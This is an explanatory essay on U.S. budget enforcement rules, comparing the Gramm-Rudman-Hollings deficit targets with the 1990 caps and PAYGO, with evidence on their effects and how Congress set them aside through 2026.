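Congress kept the deficit targets but set a new schedule for them, which began at $327 billion for FY1991 (Budget Counsel, *Budget Enforcement Act of 1990*, 1990). That figure is five times as high as the old one, partly because the new targets left out Social Security, whose surplus had helped the government meet the old ones. The table's last column subtracts CBO's projection of that surplus from the new targets to make them comparable with the targets set in 1987. All figures are in billions of dollars.

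| Fiscal year | 1987 target | 1990 target | CBO projection on the new definition, December 1990 | 1990 target on the old definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 64 | 327 | 320 | 261 |
| 1992 | 28 | 317 | 337 | 243 |
| 1993 | 0 | 236 | 252 | 153 |
| 1994 | none | 102 | 156 | 4 |
| 1995 | none | 83 | 143 | -31 |

On the old definition, the FY1991 target rose by nearly $200 billion, but the new schedule still came close to balance in FY1994 and reached a surplus in FY1995. The steep fall in the FY1994 deficit target depended partly on the savings-and-loan rescue. CBO expected deposit insurance to cost $28 billion in FY1993 and bring in $44 billion in FY1994, as the government sold the assets it had taken over.

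A month after Bush signed the Act, CBO already expected the deficit to exceed the target in every year from FY1992 on, even if Congress kept to the caps. This had no consequence at first, because the president had to adjust the targets for new forecasts in his budgets for FY1992 and FY1993. The formula is in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*. OMB starts with the latest projection of the deficit, assuming that discretionary spending equals the caps. It then subtracts the net cost of any tax and direct spending laws passed since 5 November 1990. The result is the new target:

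*Adjusted target = projected deficit with the caps kept − net cost of new tax and direct spending laws*

In CBO's figures for FY1992, the projected deficit was $337 billion and there were no new laws, so the target would rise from $317 billion to $337 billion. If Congress then passed laws with a net cost of $5 billion, the projected deficit would rise to $342 billion, but the formula would subtract the $5 billion and keep the target at $337 billion. A PAYGO sequester would remove exactly the $5 billion excess. The Act applied the sequesters for the caps and PAYGO before the one for the deficit targets, so the last one would have nothing left to cut.

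The targets could become binding again in FY1994 and FY1995, when the president was allowed but not required to adjust them for new forecasts. Without an adjustment, the old sequester would apply, which on CBO's December figures would have meant cuts of more than $50 billion in FY1994. The law gave the president until 21 January to announce the choice. For FY1994, that was the day after the next inauguration, so the winner of the 1992 election would have to make it.

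### Limits on outcomes and limits on decisions

The Congressional Research Service describes the old targets as an attempt to force future deficit reduction. The Budget Enforcement Act came with savings that Congress had already passed, and its rules were meant to stop later laws from undoing them.

The difference matters most when forecasts change. Between July and November 1990, Congress cut the projected FY1991 deficit by $35 billion. Over the same months, CBO raised its projection by $41 billion because of the weaker economy and by $16 billion for technical reasons, mainly the savings-and-loan rescue. The projected deficit therefore rose by $22 billion while Congress enacted its largest package of savings of the period. Under the old law, this would have counted as a failure and required further cuts during a recession, but under the new rules Congress had complied.

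The new rules also applied when the forecast improved. Under the old targets, if faster growth put the projected deficit $20 billion below the target, Congress could spend the $20 billion without penalty. The caps and PAYGO did not allow this, so an optimistic growth forecast was much less useful to anyone who wanted to avoid a sequester. OMB still had a reason to underestimate the cost of bills the president supported, but it had to publish CBO's estimate next to its own and explain any difference.

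The new limits also made responsibility clearer. An appropriations committee could keep within a cap by controlling its own bills, whereas the deficit also depended on interest rates, bank failures and the number of people who claimed benefits, which the committee could not control. The cuts also fell closer to whatever had caused the excess, although a uniform cut could still hit programs that had not contributed to it.

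Critics thought Congress had given up on controlling the deficit. Doyle and McCaffery (1991), in *The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990*, called the result "no fault budgeting". They noted that the Act moved the focus from reducing the deficit to controlling spending, and that the higher targets and many adjustments made a general sequester unlikely. CBO described the same shift in focus, and projected that the deficit would rise from $220 billion in FY1990 to more than $250 billion in each of the next two years even if Congress obeyed every new rule.

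The 1990 Act's controls on new laws now covered the whole year and were harder to avoid by moving a payment or passing a bill late. Existing benefit programs could still grow without a vote. Supporters called the Act "the toughest enforcement system ever" in a summary that Budget Counsel reproduces, which was a fair description of the controls on new laws but did not apply to existing benefit programs.

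The old targets had not controlled the deficit, which weakens the critics' argument. The FY1990 deficit was $220 billion despite a limit of $100 billion, so Congress gave up less control than the text of the law suggests. But it did give up a reason to negotiate. The sequester had helped bring both sides into negotiations in 1990, and nothing in the caps or PAYGO would force them to agree on another package if this one proved too small. Reischauer (1990) was fairly optimistic that it would be large enough. He told the House Budget Committee in December that even with a somewhat weaker economy, the deficit was likely to fall below 1 percent of GNP by FY1995, for the first time in 20 years.

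### The first small sequester

The new rules produced a sequester within days. The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) found that Congress had granted $20,495 million in authority for international programs, $395 million more than the cap allowed. The excess came from a drafting error in the foreign aid bill, which provided a different amount for military aid than the negotiators had intended.

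On 9 November, four days after signing the Act, Bush ordered a cut of 1.9 percent in international discretionary spending. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final OMB Sequester Report to the President and Congress* (1990) estimated that the cut would reduce outlays by $191 million. The error was in the military aid account, but by CBO's calculation that account supplied only about $97 million of the $395 million cut. Other international programs supplied the rest, including $3.5 million from the Peace Corps.

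CBO wrote in December that the new procedures "have already shown their effectiveness". The order showed that the president would promptly carry out a small cut and that the cut would stay within the category that had exceeded its limit. But it was an easy test, because nobody had meant to spend the extra money. Congress corrected the error the following April and cancelled the cut (Keith 2004, *Budget Sequesters*). Two weeks later, another small mistake led to a sequester that cut domestic programs by $13 per $1 million.

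## Whether the targets reduced the deficit

### Five years of targets and outcomes

The deficit exceeded the target in every fiscal year that ended before Congress replaced the 1987 schedule. The table shows both sets of targets beside the actual deficits and GNP shares reported by Poterba and colleagues. All figures except the last column are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Original target | Revised target | Actual deficit | Excess over the target in force | Actual deficit (% of GNP) |
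|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | 171.9 | 221.2 | 49.3 | 5.3 |
| 1987 | 144 | 144 | 149.7 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.1 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152.0 | 16.0 | 2.9 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220.4 | 120.4 | 4.1 |
| Total | 531.9 | 695.9 | 898.4 | 202.5 | |

Actual deficits from FY1986 to FY1990 totaled $898 billion, which was 69 percent above the original targets and 29 percent above the targets in force. Most of the excess over the targets in force came from FY1986, when the Act limited the sequester to $11.7 billion, and FY1990, when the savings-and-loan rescue and a slowing economy increased the deficit. From FY1987 to FY1989, deficits were only 8 percent above the targets in force, but Congress had raised two of those three targets. Deficits in those years were 41 percent above the original targets.

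Auerbach (1994), in *The U.S. Fiscal Problem*, expresses the gap between the yearly forecast test and the actual result as a formula. If Congress passes exactly enough savings to bring the projected deficit down to the target, then:

*Actual deficit = target + economic forecast error + technical forecast error*

The margin and later laws also added to the deficit. In FY1989, the margin accounted for $9.5 billion of the $16 billion excess, and everything after the test added only $6.5 billion. In FY1990, forecast errors and later laws added more than $100 billion.

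Although the deficit exceeded the targets, it might have been higher without the law. One way to estimate the law's effect is to compare actual deficits with CBO's February 1986 baseline, which projected deficits under existing policies. The baseline deficits totaled $698 billion for FY1986 to FY1989, and the actual deficits totaled $678 billion. On this comparison, the targets reduced borrowing by only 3 percent.

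The comparison is unreliable, though, because an optimistic baseline can hide real savings. Auerbach therefore divided CBO's forecast revisions into those caused by new laws, the economy and technical factors. For FY1988 to FY1993, new laws reduced each year's deficit by an average of $154 billion compared with CBO's first projection for that year, but forecast errors pushed the deficit back up. Those years include the effects of the 1990 package, so not all of the $154 billion can be credited to the targets. New laws had also reduced the deficit in every year from FY1983 on, so Congress was already passing savings before the targets existed.

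### Social Security, growth and defense

The main evidence in the law's favor is that the deficit fell from 5.3 percent of GNP in FY1986 to 2.9 percent in FY1989. Outlays fell by 1.5 percent of GNP and receipts rose by 0.8 percent. Poterba and colleagues attribute the rise in receipts mainly to economic growth rather than to changes in the tax code.

The deficit fell by $69 billion, and just over half of the drop came from Social Security. The figures below, also from Poterba and colleagues, are in billions of dollars, with small mismatches due to rounding.

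| Fiscal year | Total deficit | Social Security surplus | Deficit excluding Social Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 221 | 17 | 238 |
| 1987 | 150 | 20 | 169 |
| 1988 | 155 | 39 | 194 |
| 1989 | 152 | 52 | 205 |
| 1990 | 220 | 57 | 277 |

These surpluses came from a law Congress passed in 1983, after a commission chaired by the economist Alan Greenspan worked out a compromise to keep the pension system solvent. The law brought forward payroll tax increases, taxed some of the benefits of better-off retirees and delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months. It was unrelated to the deficit targets, but the surpluses counted toward meeting them. From FY1987 to FY1989 the total deficit hardly changed, while the deficit in the rest of the budget grew by $36 billion.

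Social Security's share of the improvement may be somewhat less than half. In FY1989 the trust fund received about $22 billion in interest and transfers from other parts of the government, which did not reduce the total deficit. If these payments grew between FY1986 and FY1989, that growth accounts for part of the rise in the surplus.

Social Security also explains less of the decline when the deficit is measured as a share of GNP. Because the economy grew in dollar terms, a deficit that stayed at $221 billion would have fallen from 5.3 percent of GNP to 4.3 percent by FY1989. The larger Social Security surplus accounts for another 0.7 percentage points, and the rest of the budget accounts for the last 0.7 points, or about $34 billion. Some of that $34 billion came from tax receipts that rose with the economy. But the deficit might have grown without the Act, so the Act's effect could be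 larger than this arithmetic suggests.

Poterba and colleagues also report what the deficit would have been with unemployment held at 6 percent. These figures are for calendar years and use slightly different accounting.

| Calendar year | Reported deficit (% of GNP) | Deficit adjusted for the business cycle (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 1986 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| 1987 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
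| 1988 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

Between 1986 and 1989 the reported deficit fell by 2.3 percent of GNP, but the adjusted deficit fell by only 0.6 percent. By this measure, about three-quarters of the improvement came from the stronger economy. The adjusted deficit fell only in 1987, when asset sales and the temporary gain from tax reform helped the budget, and then rose slightly in each of the next two years.

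Adjusting for inflation as well makes the improvement look much larger, with the deficit falling from 3.9 percent of GNP in 1986 to 1.8 percent in 1989. Inflation reduces the real value of what the government owes, and this measure counts that reduction as income. But the extra improvement came from faster inflation, which the targets did not cause.

Defense spending fell from 6.5 percent of GNP in FY1986 to 5.9 percent in FY1989. Reischauer pointed out that Congress and the public had turned against further defense increases before the Act. In March 1984, Reagan himself had cut his three-year request for defense spending authority by $57 billion. Reischauer also reported the opposing argument, that the Act turned a general wish for restraint into actual cuts. Both could be true, since the threat of a sequester would have strengthened members who already wanted to spend less on defense.

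### Programs the sequester could cut

Reischauer credited the Act with the slow growth of discretionary spending outside defense. Charles Schultze, an economist who contributed to the volume by Poterba and colleagues, instead credited eight years of huge deficits, which he thought had kept even the biggest spenders in Congress from proposing new programs. On this view, Congress would have limited this spending even without the targets.

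Schultze's figures give some support to this. Spending on civilian programs, leaving out Social Security, Medicare's hospital insurance and interest, fell from 9.9 percent of GNP in FY1980 to 8.4 percent in FY1985, before the Act could affect it, and to 7.6 percent by FY1990. The decline was almost twice as large in the five years before the Act as in the five years after. However, the earlier cuts may have been easier, and holding down what was left may have taken more pressure. David Stockman, Reagan's first budget director, said that some of the programs cut in 1981, such as a large public jobs program, were recent additions without much lasting support.

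The deficit put pressure on the whole budget, but the sequester threatened only part of it, so comparing programs the sequester could cut with programs it could not helps separate its effect from the deficit's. Hahm, Kamlet and colleagues (1992) built their analysis on this difference in *The Influence of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act on Federal Budgetary Outcomes, 1986-1989*. They modeled budget talks as a negotiation among many players, each defending particular programs and agencies. Other accounts modeled two players, Congress and the president, each with a single set of preferences. Players whose programs faced a sequester had a reason to settle on a budget that would prevent it, while those whose programs were exempt did not.

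If this model is right, the Act should have slowed spending on exposed programs and done little to restrain exempt ones. Hahm and colleagues found this pattern in FY1986 to FY1989. The Act held down outlays for exposed programs, while exempt programs grew faster, if they changed at all. They estimated that the Act had reduced outlays overall by $59 billion by FY1989, and that it worked better after the 1987 changes. They also compared actual budgets with estimated budgets without the Act, and concluded that it had partly restored the spending priorities of the years before Reagan. This fits a formula that cut defense heavily and spared the main benefit programs.

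If the $59 billion is the reduction in FY1989 alone, outlays that year would have been about 5 percent higher without the Act, and the deficit would have been about $211 billion, or 4.1 percent of GNP instead of 2.9 percent. If the $59 billion is a four-year total, the average reduction was only about $15 billion a year. Either way, the FY1989 deficit was more than twice the original target of $72 billion.

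The difference in growth between exposed and exempt programs could overstate the effect of the sequester. Congress exempted programs that it particularly wanted to protect, and many of these might have grown faster anyway. Social Security and Medicaid grow with the number of people who qualify for them, while defense, the largest exposed program, was losing support before the Act.

The cycle-adjusted deficit rose slightly in 1988 and 1989, which also seems to conflict with the finding that the Act worked better after 1987. Both results can be right because they measure different things. The Act could have held outlays below what they would otherwise have been, while growth in exempt programs or weaker revenue kept the deficit from falling.

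### Later statistical work

Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, explains how a law that a simple majority can repeal could still change how that majority behaves. Suppose every member of Congress would like a smaller deficit but also wants money for a favorite program. A member who gives up that program alone loses the money and barely changes the deficit, so everyone keeps asking for more. An overall limit forces members to compete for a fixed sum, and they may all prefer the result. For more on this question, Auerbach's 1994 paper refers readers to Gramlich's *U.S. Federal Budget Deficits and Gramm-Rudman-Hollings* (1990), a short article in the *American Economic Review*. The argument about competition is weaker for exempt programs, whose supporters did not face the same competition under the limit.

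Auerbach tested whether Congress responded differently to deficits and to weak growth under different budget rules. One test used yearly changes in nondefense discretionary spending. From FY1987 to FY1990, each extra dollar of deficit was associated with a 16-cent lower change in spending the next year. From FY1975 to FY1985, before the Act, there was no clear relationship. A fixed target would be expected to produce this pattern, since a larger deficit means Congress has to save more to reach it. But Auerbach estimated three numbers from only four yearly observations under the Act, so almost any pattern could have produced a close fit.

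A second test used CBO's roughly twice-yearly reports on how new laws had changed its projections, with nine observations for the period of the Act. In an average half-year under the Act, new laws raised revenue by 0.06 percent of potential GDP (what the economy would produce at normal capacity) and cut non-interest spending by 0.08 percent. From the 1990 reform until 1999, the average effect of new laws on the deficit was close to zero. Congress therefore passed more savings under the targets than under the rules that replaced them.

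These savings might have been a response to large deficits rather than to the Act. Auerbach estimated what the averages would have been if the budget and the economy had been in their typical condition for the whole period from 1984 to 2007, and found that the revenue increases remained but the spending cuts disappeared. This result weakens the case for the Act, but the adjustment may also remove some of the Act's effect, because a fixed target is supposed to make Congress respond more strongly to a large deficit.

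The same test provides weak evidence of the problem economists had warned about. When the economy weakened under the Act, new laws tended to raise taxes and cut spending, while in the later periods they tended to do the opposite, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. Auerbach also left out the half-years in which Congress adopted the 1985 Act and its 1990 replacement, because he could not tell whether a new rule had caused the savings passed along with it. This keeps the large 1990 package from distorting the results, but it also excludes any credit the Act deserves for bringing about the 1990 negotiations.

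Both of Auerbach's papers show more clearly that the Act affected when savings came. Before 1985 and after 1990, new laws on average increased the current year's deficit and reduced later ones. Under the Act, much more of the reduction came in the year Congress passed each law, and in the 1994 paper's figures little of it remained five years later. Auerbach cites Reischauer's estimate that half of the deficit reduction under the Act came from one-time savings.

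Not all of these were obvious accounting tricks. The 1986 tax reform ended a tax credit for companies that bought equipment and, in partial exchange, cut the tax rate on corporate profits. Ending the credit raised money immediately, while the lower rate reduced revenue over many years. Auerbach concluded in 1994 that neither Gramm-Rudman-Hollings nor the rules that followed it had achieved a sustained reduction in the deficit.

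Financial markets provide evidence of what investors expected. For *The Effect of Deficit-Reduction Laws on Real Interest Rates*, Elmendorf (1996) read two newspapers from the months before Congress passed the 1985 and 1990 laws. Before looking at the markets, he picked 14 days for each law when the news had clearly made it more or less likely to pass. Real interest rates, meaning rates after expected inflation, cannot be observed directly, so he inferred their direction from ordinary interest rates, the dollar, commodity prices and share prices. For example, if ordinary interest rates and the dollar both fell, he concluded that the real rate had fallen.

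Real interest rates generally fell on good news about the laws and rose on bad news, a pattern unlikely to be a coincidence. Investors evidently thought the laws would reduce government borrowing or spending. But the method shows the direction of the rate changes, not their size, and investors in 1985 could not know how Congress would later treat the targets. Elmendorf also writes that both laws apparently made the deficit smaller than it would otherwise have been, but he relies on Reischauer and CBO, so this is not independent evidence.

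### Judgments on the Act

Budget figures can separate the growth of the Social Security surplus from the rest of the deficit, and economists can estimate the effect of the business cycle, but the Act's own contribution to the improvement is harder to measure. The law applied to the whole federal government, so there is no similar government without targets to compare it with. Pressure from the deficit, the turn against defense spending and the threat of a sequester also all pushed spending down in the same few years. Observers could therefore agree on most of the figures and still disagree about whether the Act had worked.

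The Christian Science Monitor called the Act a success in October 1989 and left Social Security out of its calculation to answer the most common objection. By its figures, the deficit without Social Security fell from 5.5 percent of GNP in 1985 to about 3.8 percent in 1989. It had already fallen from 6.1 to 5.5 percent between 1983 and 1985, so the yearly decline increased only from about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. The article's forecast for FY1990, based on the more pessimistic congressional estimates, was about 3.5 percent, but the actual figure was about 5.1 percent.

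Mitchell (1992) argued in the Heritage Foundation's *Washington's Budget Binge* that the Act had worked "tolerably well" despite the gimmicks. After inflation, domestic spending had grown by 1.1 percent a year under the Act and by 8.4 percent under the 1990 rules. However, benefit programs accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth after 1990, and the Act had exempted or protected most of them too. The 1990 rules also took effect during a recession, which raises spending on benefits. Mitchell's figures also show that domestic discretionary spending fell by 1.2 percent a year over Reagan's two terms but rose by 1.0 percent a year under the Act. Since those periods overlap, the main reductions must have come before the Act.

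In *Playing By the Rules*, an essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Chari and Miller (1991) complained that the government was running "ever larger budget deficits" despite the Act. The deficit did jump in FY1990, but it had been roughly flat for the three years before. Rudolph Penner, who was involved in drafting the Act while he was CBO's director, criticized it at a 1990 conference recorded by Poterba and colleagues. He said Democrats had expected the Act to force Reagan to raise taxes to protect defense, but Reagan was willing to give up some defense spending instead. Penner added that the law was easy to cheat on, and that Congress changed the targets on the rare occasions when they were binding.

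Poterba reached a more favorable conclusion, that targets can focus a budget negotiation but cannot replace it. The targets gave Congress and the press a common standard for comparing budget plans, which may have encouraged both sides to propose smaller deficits. The sequester also let members blame painful cuts on an earlier Congress. But Poterba argued that one Congress cannot bind a later one without a constitutional amendment, and that even an amendment might fail because politicians could change the accounting rules.

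Reischauer made a similar point in April 1990, telling the House subcommittee that the budget process worked badly because of "profound political differences" over how to reduce the deficit. He was very skeptical that another procedural law would solve the problem. The findings of Hahm and colleagues fit this view. The sequester seems to have restrained the programs it threatened, but it could not raise taxes or cut Social Security, two of the issues that most divided the parties.

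## 1991 to 2026: how the replacement rules held

### Forecast errors and new laws

The 1990 rules limited new tax and spending decisions, so the deficit could exceed the projection without anyone breaking the rules. In December 1990 CBO projected a deficit of $170 billion for FY1993, counting the savings from that year's package. The actual deficit was $255 billion. House Republicans asked GAO to explain such gaps, and GAO's *Budget Reconciliation* (1994) traced them through CBO's successive estimates. Figures are in billions of dollars, and the FY1995 result is CBO's projection from August 1994.

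| Change since December 1990 | FY1993 | FY1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit projected in December 1990 | 170 | 29 |
| New laws | +13 | -46 |
| Economy | +47 | +45 |
| Deposit insurance | -56 | +11 |
| Medicare and Medicaid | +24 | +46 |
| Other major benefit programs | +25 | +29 |
| Other technical changes | +32 | +48 |
| Actual or latest projected deficit | 255 | 162 |

New laws accounted for $13 billion of the $85 billion overshoot in FY1993, or about 15 percent. The weak economy added $47 billion. Benefit programs, whose growth PAYGO did not cover, cost $49 billion more than CBO had expected. The rescue of banks and savings and loans cost less that year than CBO had projected; otherwise, the overshoot would have been $141 billion.

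Much of the bad news came early. In January 1991, less than three months after Bush signed the package, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) raised its FY1993 projection to $215 billion. CBO had known in the fall that the economy was weakening, but it had to estimate the package's savings using the assumptions behind the latest budget resolution. Those assumptions were close to private forecasts and less optimistic than OMB's, so deliberate optimism at CBO probably doesn't explain the error.

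GAO also checked whether the package had produced the promised savings. It examined 38 of the provisions on benefits and fees: the eight largest and a random sample of 30 others. Agency officials said that 32 of them, with 84 percent of the sample's estimated savings, had reduced the deficit. The other six had not, although they accounted for $12.5 billion of the estimated savings. The largest of these required the agency that insures bank deposits to take steps it was already taking or about to take. Another, a fee on international travelers, conflicted with an aviation agreement, and the government returned the money.

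Officials could give an exact figure for only five provisions. One of these, a new railroad safety fee, raised $80 million in its first three years, against an estimate of $91 million. For most of the rest, GAO relied on the judgment of the people who ran the programs. Its sample also left out the tax increases and the spending caps. Still, most of the evidence suggests that Congress largely kept its promises and that the forecast was wrong.

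GAO worried that lawmakers would stop making hard choices if the deficit rose despite them. No procedure required Congress to compare the deficit with the path it had expected when it passed a package. GAO suggested a regular review. If the gap exceeded a set amount, members would have to vote either to accept the higher deficit or to recover some or all of the difference. This would have made Congress address the actual deficit without letting a recession trigger automatic cuts.

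### Reischauer's proposal and Clinton's choice

Reischauer (1991) told a House task force in October 1991 that, judging by the earlier laws, "when targets become too tough to meet, the targets get raised". He was talking about the new spending caps, which would require appropriations about 5 percent below the baseline in FY1994 and about 8 percent below it in FY1995.

He added that "such a retreat is not inevitable". Congress could prepare by appropriating less than the FY1993 caps allowed, since some of that money would otherwise be spent in FY1994. Instead, to stay within the FY1992 outlay limits, it had already delayed when agencies could commit some of their money, which pushed spending into FY1993. The new rules made it harder to gain from moving spending between years but did not end the practice.

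Reischauer also suggested setting targets for deficit reduction instead of for the deficit itself. The law could require savings of, say, $35 billion to $50 billion a year for a number of years, or until the deficit fell to a chosen level. If a recession raised the projected deficit by $50 billion, a fixed deficit target would require Congress to find another $50 billion in savings, while Reischauer's plan would leave the required savings unchanged. The plan would also require Congress to keep reducing the deficit, whereas PAYGO only required it to avoid increasing the deficit.

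He also wanted a stronger penalty, possibly an automatic surcharge on personal and corporate income taxes, because the existing sequester fully or partly exempted 95 percent of mandatory programs. Congress did not adopt the plan. It would have had its own weakness because savings are measured against a baseline, and GAO's six failed provisions show that a law can save money on paper without reducing the deficit.

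Fixed deficit targets could still have returned in January 1993, when the new president had to decide whether to adjust the FY1994 target for new forecasts. Reischauer had said that if the outlook worsened, refusing to adjust the target would amount to calling a new budget summit, because it would revive the threat of a large sequester. Clinton chose to adjust it on 21 January, his first full day in office (Clinton 1993, *Message to the Congress on Adjustment of the National Deficit*). The White House said that leaving the target alone could have meant cuts of 11 percent in accounts such as defense.

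Clinton adjusted the FY1995 target too. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1994), this was the first adjustment that lowered a target. It had no effect on the actual deficit. Clinton had given up the threat of a sequester, but he still signed another large package of savings in August 1993.

### What produced the surpluses

The 1993 package raised taxes, mainly on people with high incomes, and cut spending. Official estimates put its savings at $496 billion over five years, about the same as for the 1990 package. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) records that the package also extended PAYGO through FY1998 and set new caps for FY1996 to FY1998. In 1997, Congress extended both controls through FY2002 as part of an agreement to balance the budget by that year. The government ran a surplus in FY1998, its first in nearly 30 years, and in each of the next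 three years.

GAO's figures help separate the causes of the fall in the deficit up to the mid-1990s. The deficit fell by $128 billion, from $290 billion in FY1992 to a projected $162 billion in FY1995. Laws passed from the 1990 package onward reduced the deficit by $60 billion in FY1992 and $209 billion in FY1995, an increase of $149 billion. The economy was worse than the July 1990 forecast by about the same amount in both years. The forecast had itself assumed a falling deficit, and changes in the cost of bank rescues complicate the comparison, but new laws clearly accounted for much of the drop.

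In January 1991, CBO expected the 1990 package to save $160 billion in FY1995, including $39 billion from tax increases and $62 billion from keeping future appropriations within the caps. The end of the Cold War made those appropriations easier to hold down, because defense was more than half of discretionary spending. The caps kept Congress from using the defense savings to expand other programs beyond the overall limit, but they were not the only reason for the defense cuts, which many members would have supported anyway.

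The boom matters more for the final step to surplus. The 1997 agreement was supposed to balance the budget in 2002, but the budget reached balance in 1998. Orszag (2007), then CBO's director, told the House Budget Committee in *Issues in Reinstating a Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Requirement* that the rules had contributed to the improvement, "if only by discouraging the adoption of policies that would have worsened ...". He thought most of the improvement probably had other direct causes, and attributed the continued surpluses after 1998 to a surge in tax revenue.

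Auerbach estimates that new laws between the 1990 reform and 1999 had little average effect on the deficit, which is the result PAYGO was meant to produce. Most tax and benefit laws from 1991 to 1997 paid for themselves, and the scorecard showed a zero balance or net savings at the end of each session. Congress cancelled some of those savings by law so that they could not pay for later tax cuts or benefits. The 1997 Act, for instance, kept that year's savings off the scorecard. Higher revenue from the boom could therefore go toward reducing the deficit until it was gone.

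### How Congress set the rules aside

After surpluses appeared, PAYGO still required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Congress at first left the rules in place, but it used their exceptions and then added new ones.

The emergency exemption was the easiest to use. Emergency funding for 1999 covered peacekeeping in Bosnia and Year 2000 computer repairs, whose deadline was known well in advance. The FY2000 appropriations included $23.7 billion of emergency spending. Congress also specified in law that parts of one FY2000 appropriation act would count as direct spending, which exempted them from the caps. Without that clause, according to CBO's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999), the government would have had to cut its main category of discretionary spending by 3 percent.

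Congress then raised the caps for FY2001. In every year from 1999 to 2002, appropriations exceeded the limits that it had set in 1997.

Congress weakened PAYGO mainly through tax cuts. CBO estimated that the 2001 tax cut would cost $551 billion through FY2006, and the law did not offset any of it. Congress avoided a sequester by ordering OMB to remove costs from the scorecard. These removals totaled more than $700 billion for FY2001 and later years, mostly from the 2001 tax cut. The last of these orders, which President George W. Bush signed on 2 December 2002, passed with wide support in both chambers and set every remaining balance to zero. The caps and the PAYGO requirement for new laws had expired two months earlier, and the budget was back in deficit.

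CRS's *The Statutory PAYGO Process for Budget Enforcement* (2009) notes that OMB found Congress in compliance with PAYGO every year, but that in some years this depended on emergency labels or special accounting instructions covering tens of billions of dollars, and sometimes more than $100 billion. The president never ordered a PAYGO sequester in those 12 years. Orszag thought the threat of one might still have deterred some costly bills. He also warned that any set of budget rules tends to lose its effect when policymakers no longer support its purpose.

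The caps and PAYGO nevertheless lasted longer than the fixed deficit targets. The targets became unworkable when the deficit was too large, and Congress rewrote the first schedule after less than two years and abandoned the second after three. It mostly kept to the 1990 rules for about eight years, through a recession and a change of president, until the deficit disappeared and the rules lost support. But the 1990 rules were also easier to follow, because a Congress that passed no costly new laws could comply without reducing the deficit at all.

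### PAYGO from 2010 and the caps of 2011

Congress revived PAYGO in 2010, in a law that also raised the debt limit. OMB now keeps two scorecards. One averages the cost of new laws over five years and the other over ten, so a law that costs $10 billion over five years adds $2 billion to each year of the first scorecard. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when a session of Congress ends, the president must cut direct spending by that amount. If both do, the president must cut the larger amount.

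This version has never caused a sequester either. CRS's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) adds up what Congress kept off the scorecards or removed from them between 2010 and 2025. The columns measure many of the same laws over different periods, so adding them would count those laws more than once.

| How Congress avoided the cost | Five-year scorecard ($ trillion) | Ten-year scorecard ($ trillion) |
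|---|---|---|
| Exemptions in the 2010 Act, including emergencies | 2.48 | 2.40 |
| Exemptions written into later laws | 4.70 | 7.83 |
| Balances erased afterward | 4.88 | 6.85 |
| Total | 12.07 | 17.07 |

The largest exemption, $3.9 trillion over ten years, was for a 2012 law that continued most of the tax cuts of the previous decade. Both parties used these methods. Congress exempted the 2017 tax cut and much of the pandemic relief of 2020. It allowed the cost of the 2021 relief law to be recorded on the scorecards but kept postponing the spending cuts it would have triggered. A December 2021 law moved the 2022 balances to 2023, and a law a year later moved the 2023 and 2024 balances to 2025 (CRS 2026). In December 2024, Congress set the balances to zero.

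Congress brought back caps in the Budget Control Act of 2011, part of another debt-limit deal. The act limited discretionary spending for ten years and set up a joint committee of Congress to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would follow, half of them from defense. This was close to Gramm's idea in 1985, except that the size of the cuts depended on how far the savings fell short rather than on a deficit forecast.

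The committee failed. Congress delayed the cuts by two months, but on 1 March 2013 President Barack Obama ordered a sequester of about $85 billion. Democrats wanted higher taxes in any replacement and Republicans refused, so neither side could pass an alternative. Congress left most of the cuts in place for the rest of the fiscal year, whereas the full sequester of 1989 had lasted about nine weeks.

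Congress raised the caps through laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt. The caps expired after FY2021, and there were none for the next two years.

Even so, the caps seem to have restrained spending. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that nondefense appropriations in 2026 are about 1 percent of GDP, or $370 billion, lower than if they had kept their 2010 share of GDP. It attributes much of the decline to the 2011 Act. Starting from 2010 probably makes the decline look larger, because the economy was still weak that year. But PAYGO achieved nothing comparable in the same period.

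One likely reason for the difference is that caps apply to bills Congress has to pass every year. To spend more, Congress had to agree on a higher cap, and each of the four laws set one. But a single sentence can exempt the whole cost of a tax cut from PAYGO.

A 2023 debt-limit deal brought the caps back for FY2024 and FY2025 only. Emergency spending was again exempt "up to any amount", in the words of CRS's *The Fiscal Responsibility Act (FRA) in FY2025* (2024). CBO's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2025* estimated that appropriations for that year would not require a sequester, although the final decision belonged to OMB.

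### The 2025 tax law and the position in 2026

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed a tax and spending law that made most of the 2017 tax cuts permanent. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) shows that that year's laws, mainly this one, added $4.4 trillion to projected deficits through 2035. They left a yearly cost of $529 billion on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion on the ten-year one.

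The result depended heavily on the baseline. The PAYGO Act requires one in which temporary tax cuts expire on schedule, so extending them counts as a cost. The administration argued that the baseline should assume the 2017 cuts would continue, and on that basis the same law saved $1.4 trillion. The two estimates differed by nearly $6 trillion. OMB used the required baseline for the scorecards and noted its objection. A limit on decisions avoids most disputes about economic growth, but people can still argue over what would have happened without the decision.

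The 2010 Act would have required a sequester of $529 billion in FY2026. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* estimated that the actual cuts could have reached only $200 billion, because so much direct spending is exempt. The cuts did not happen, because a government funding bill signed on 12 November 2025 set both scorecards to zero.

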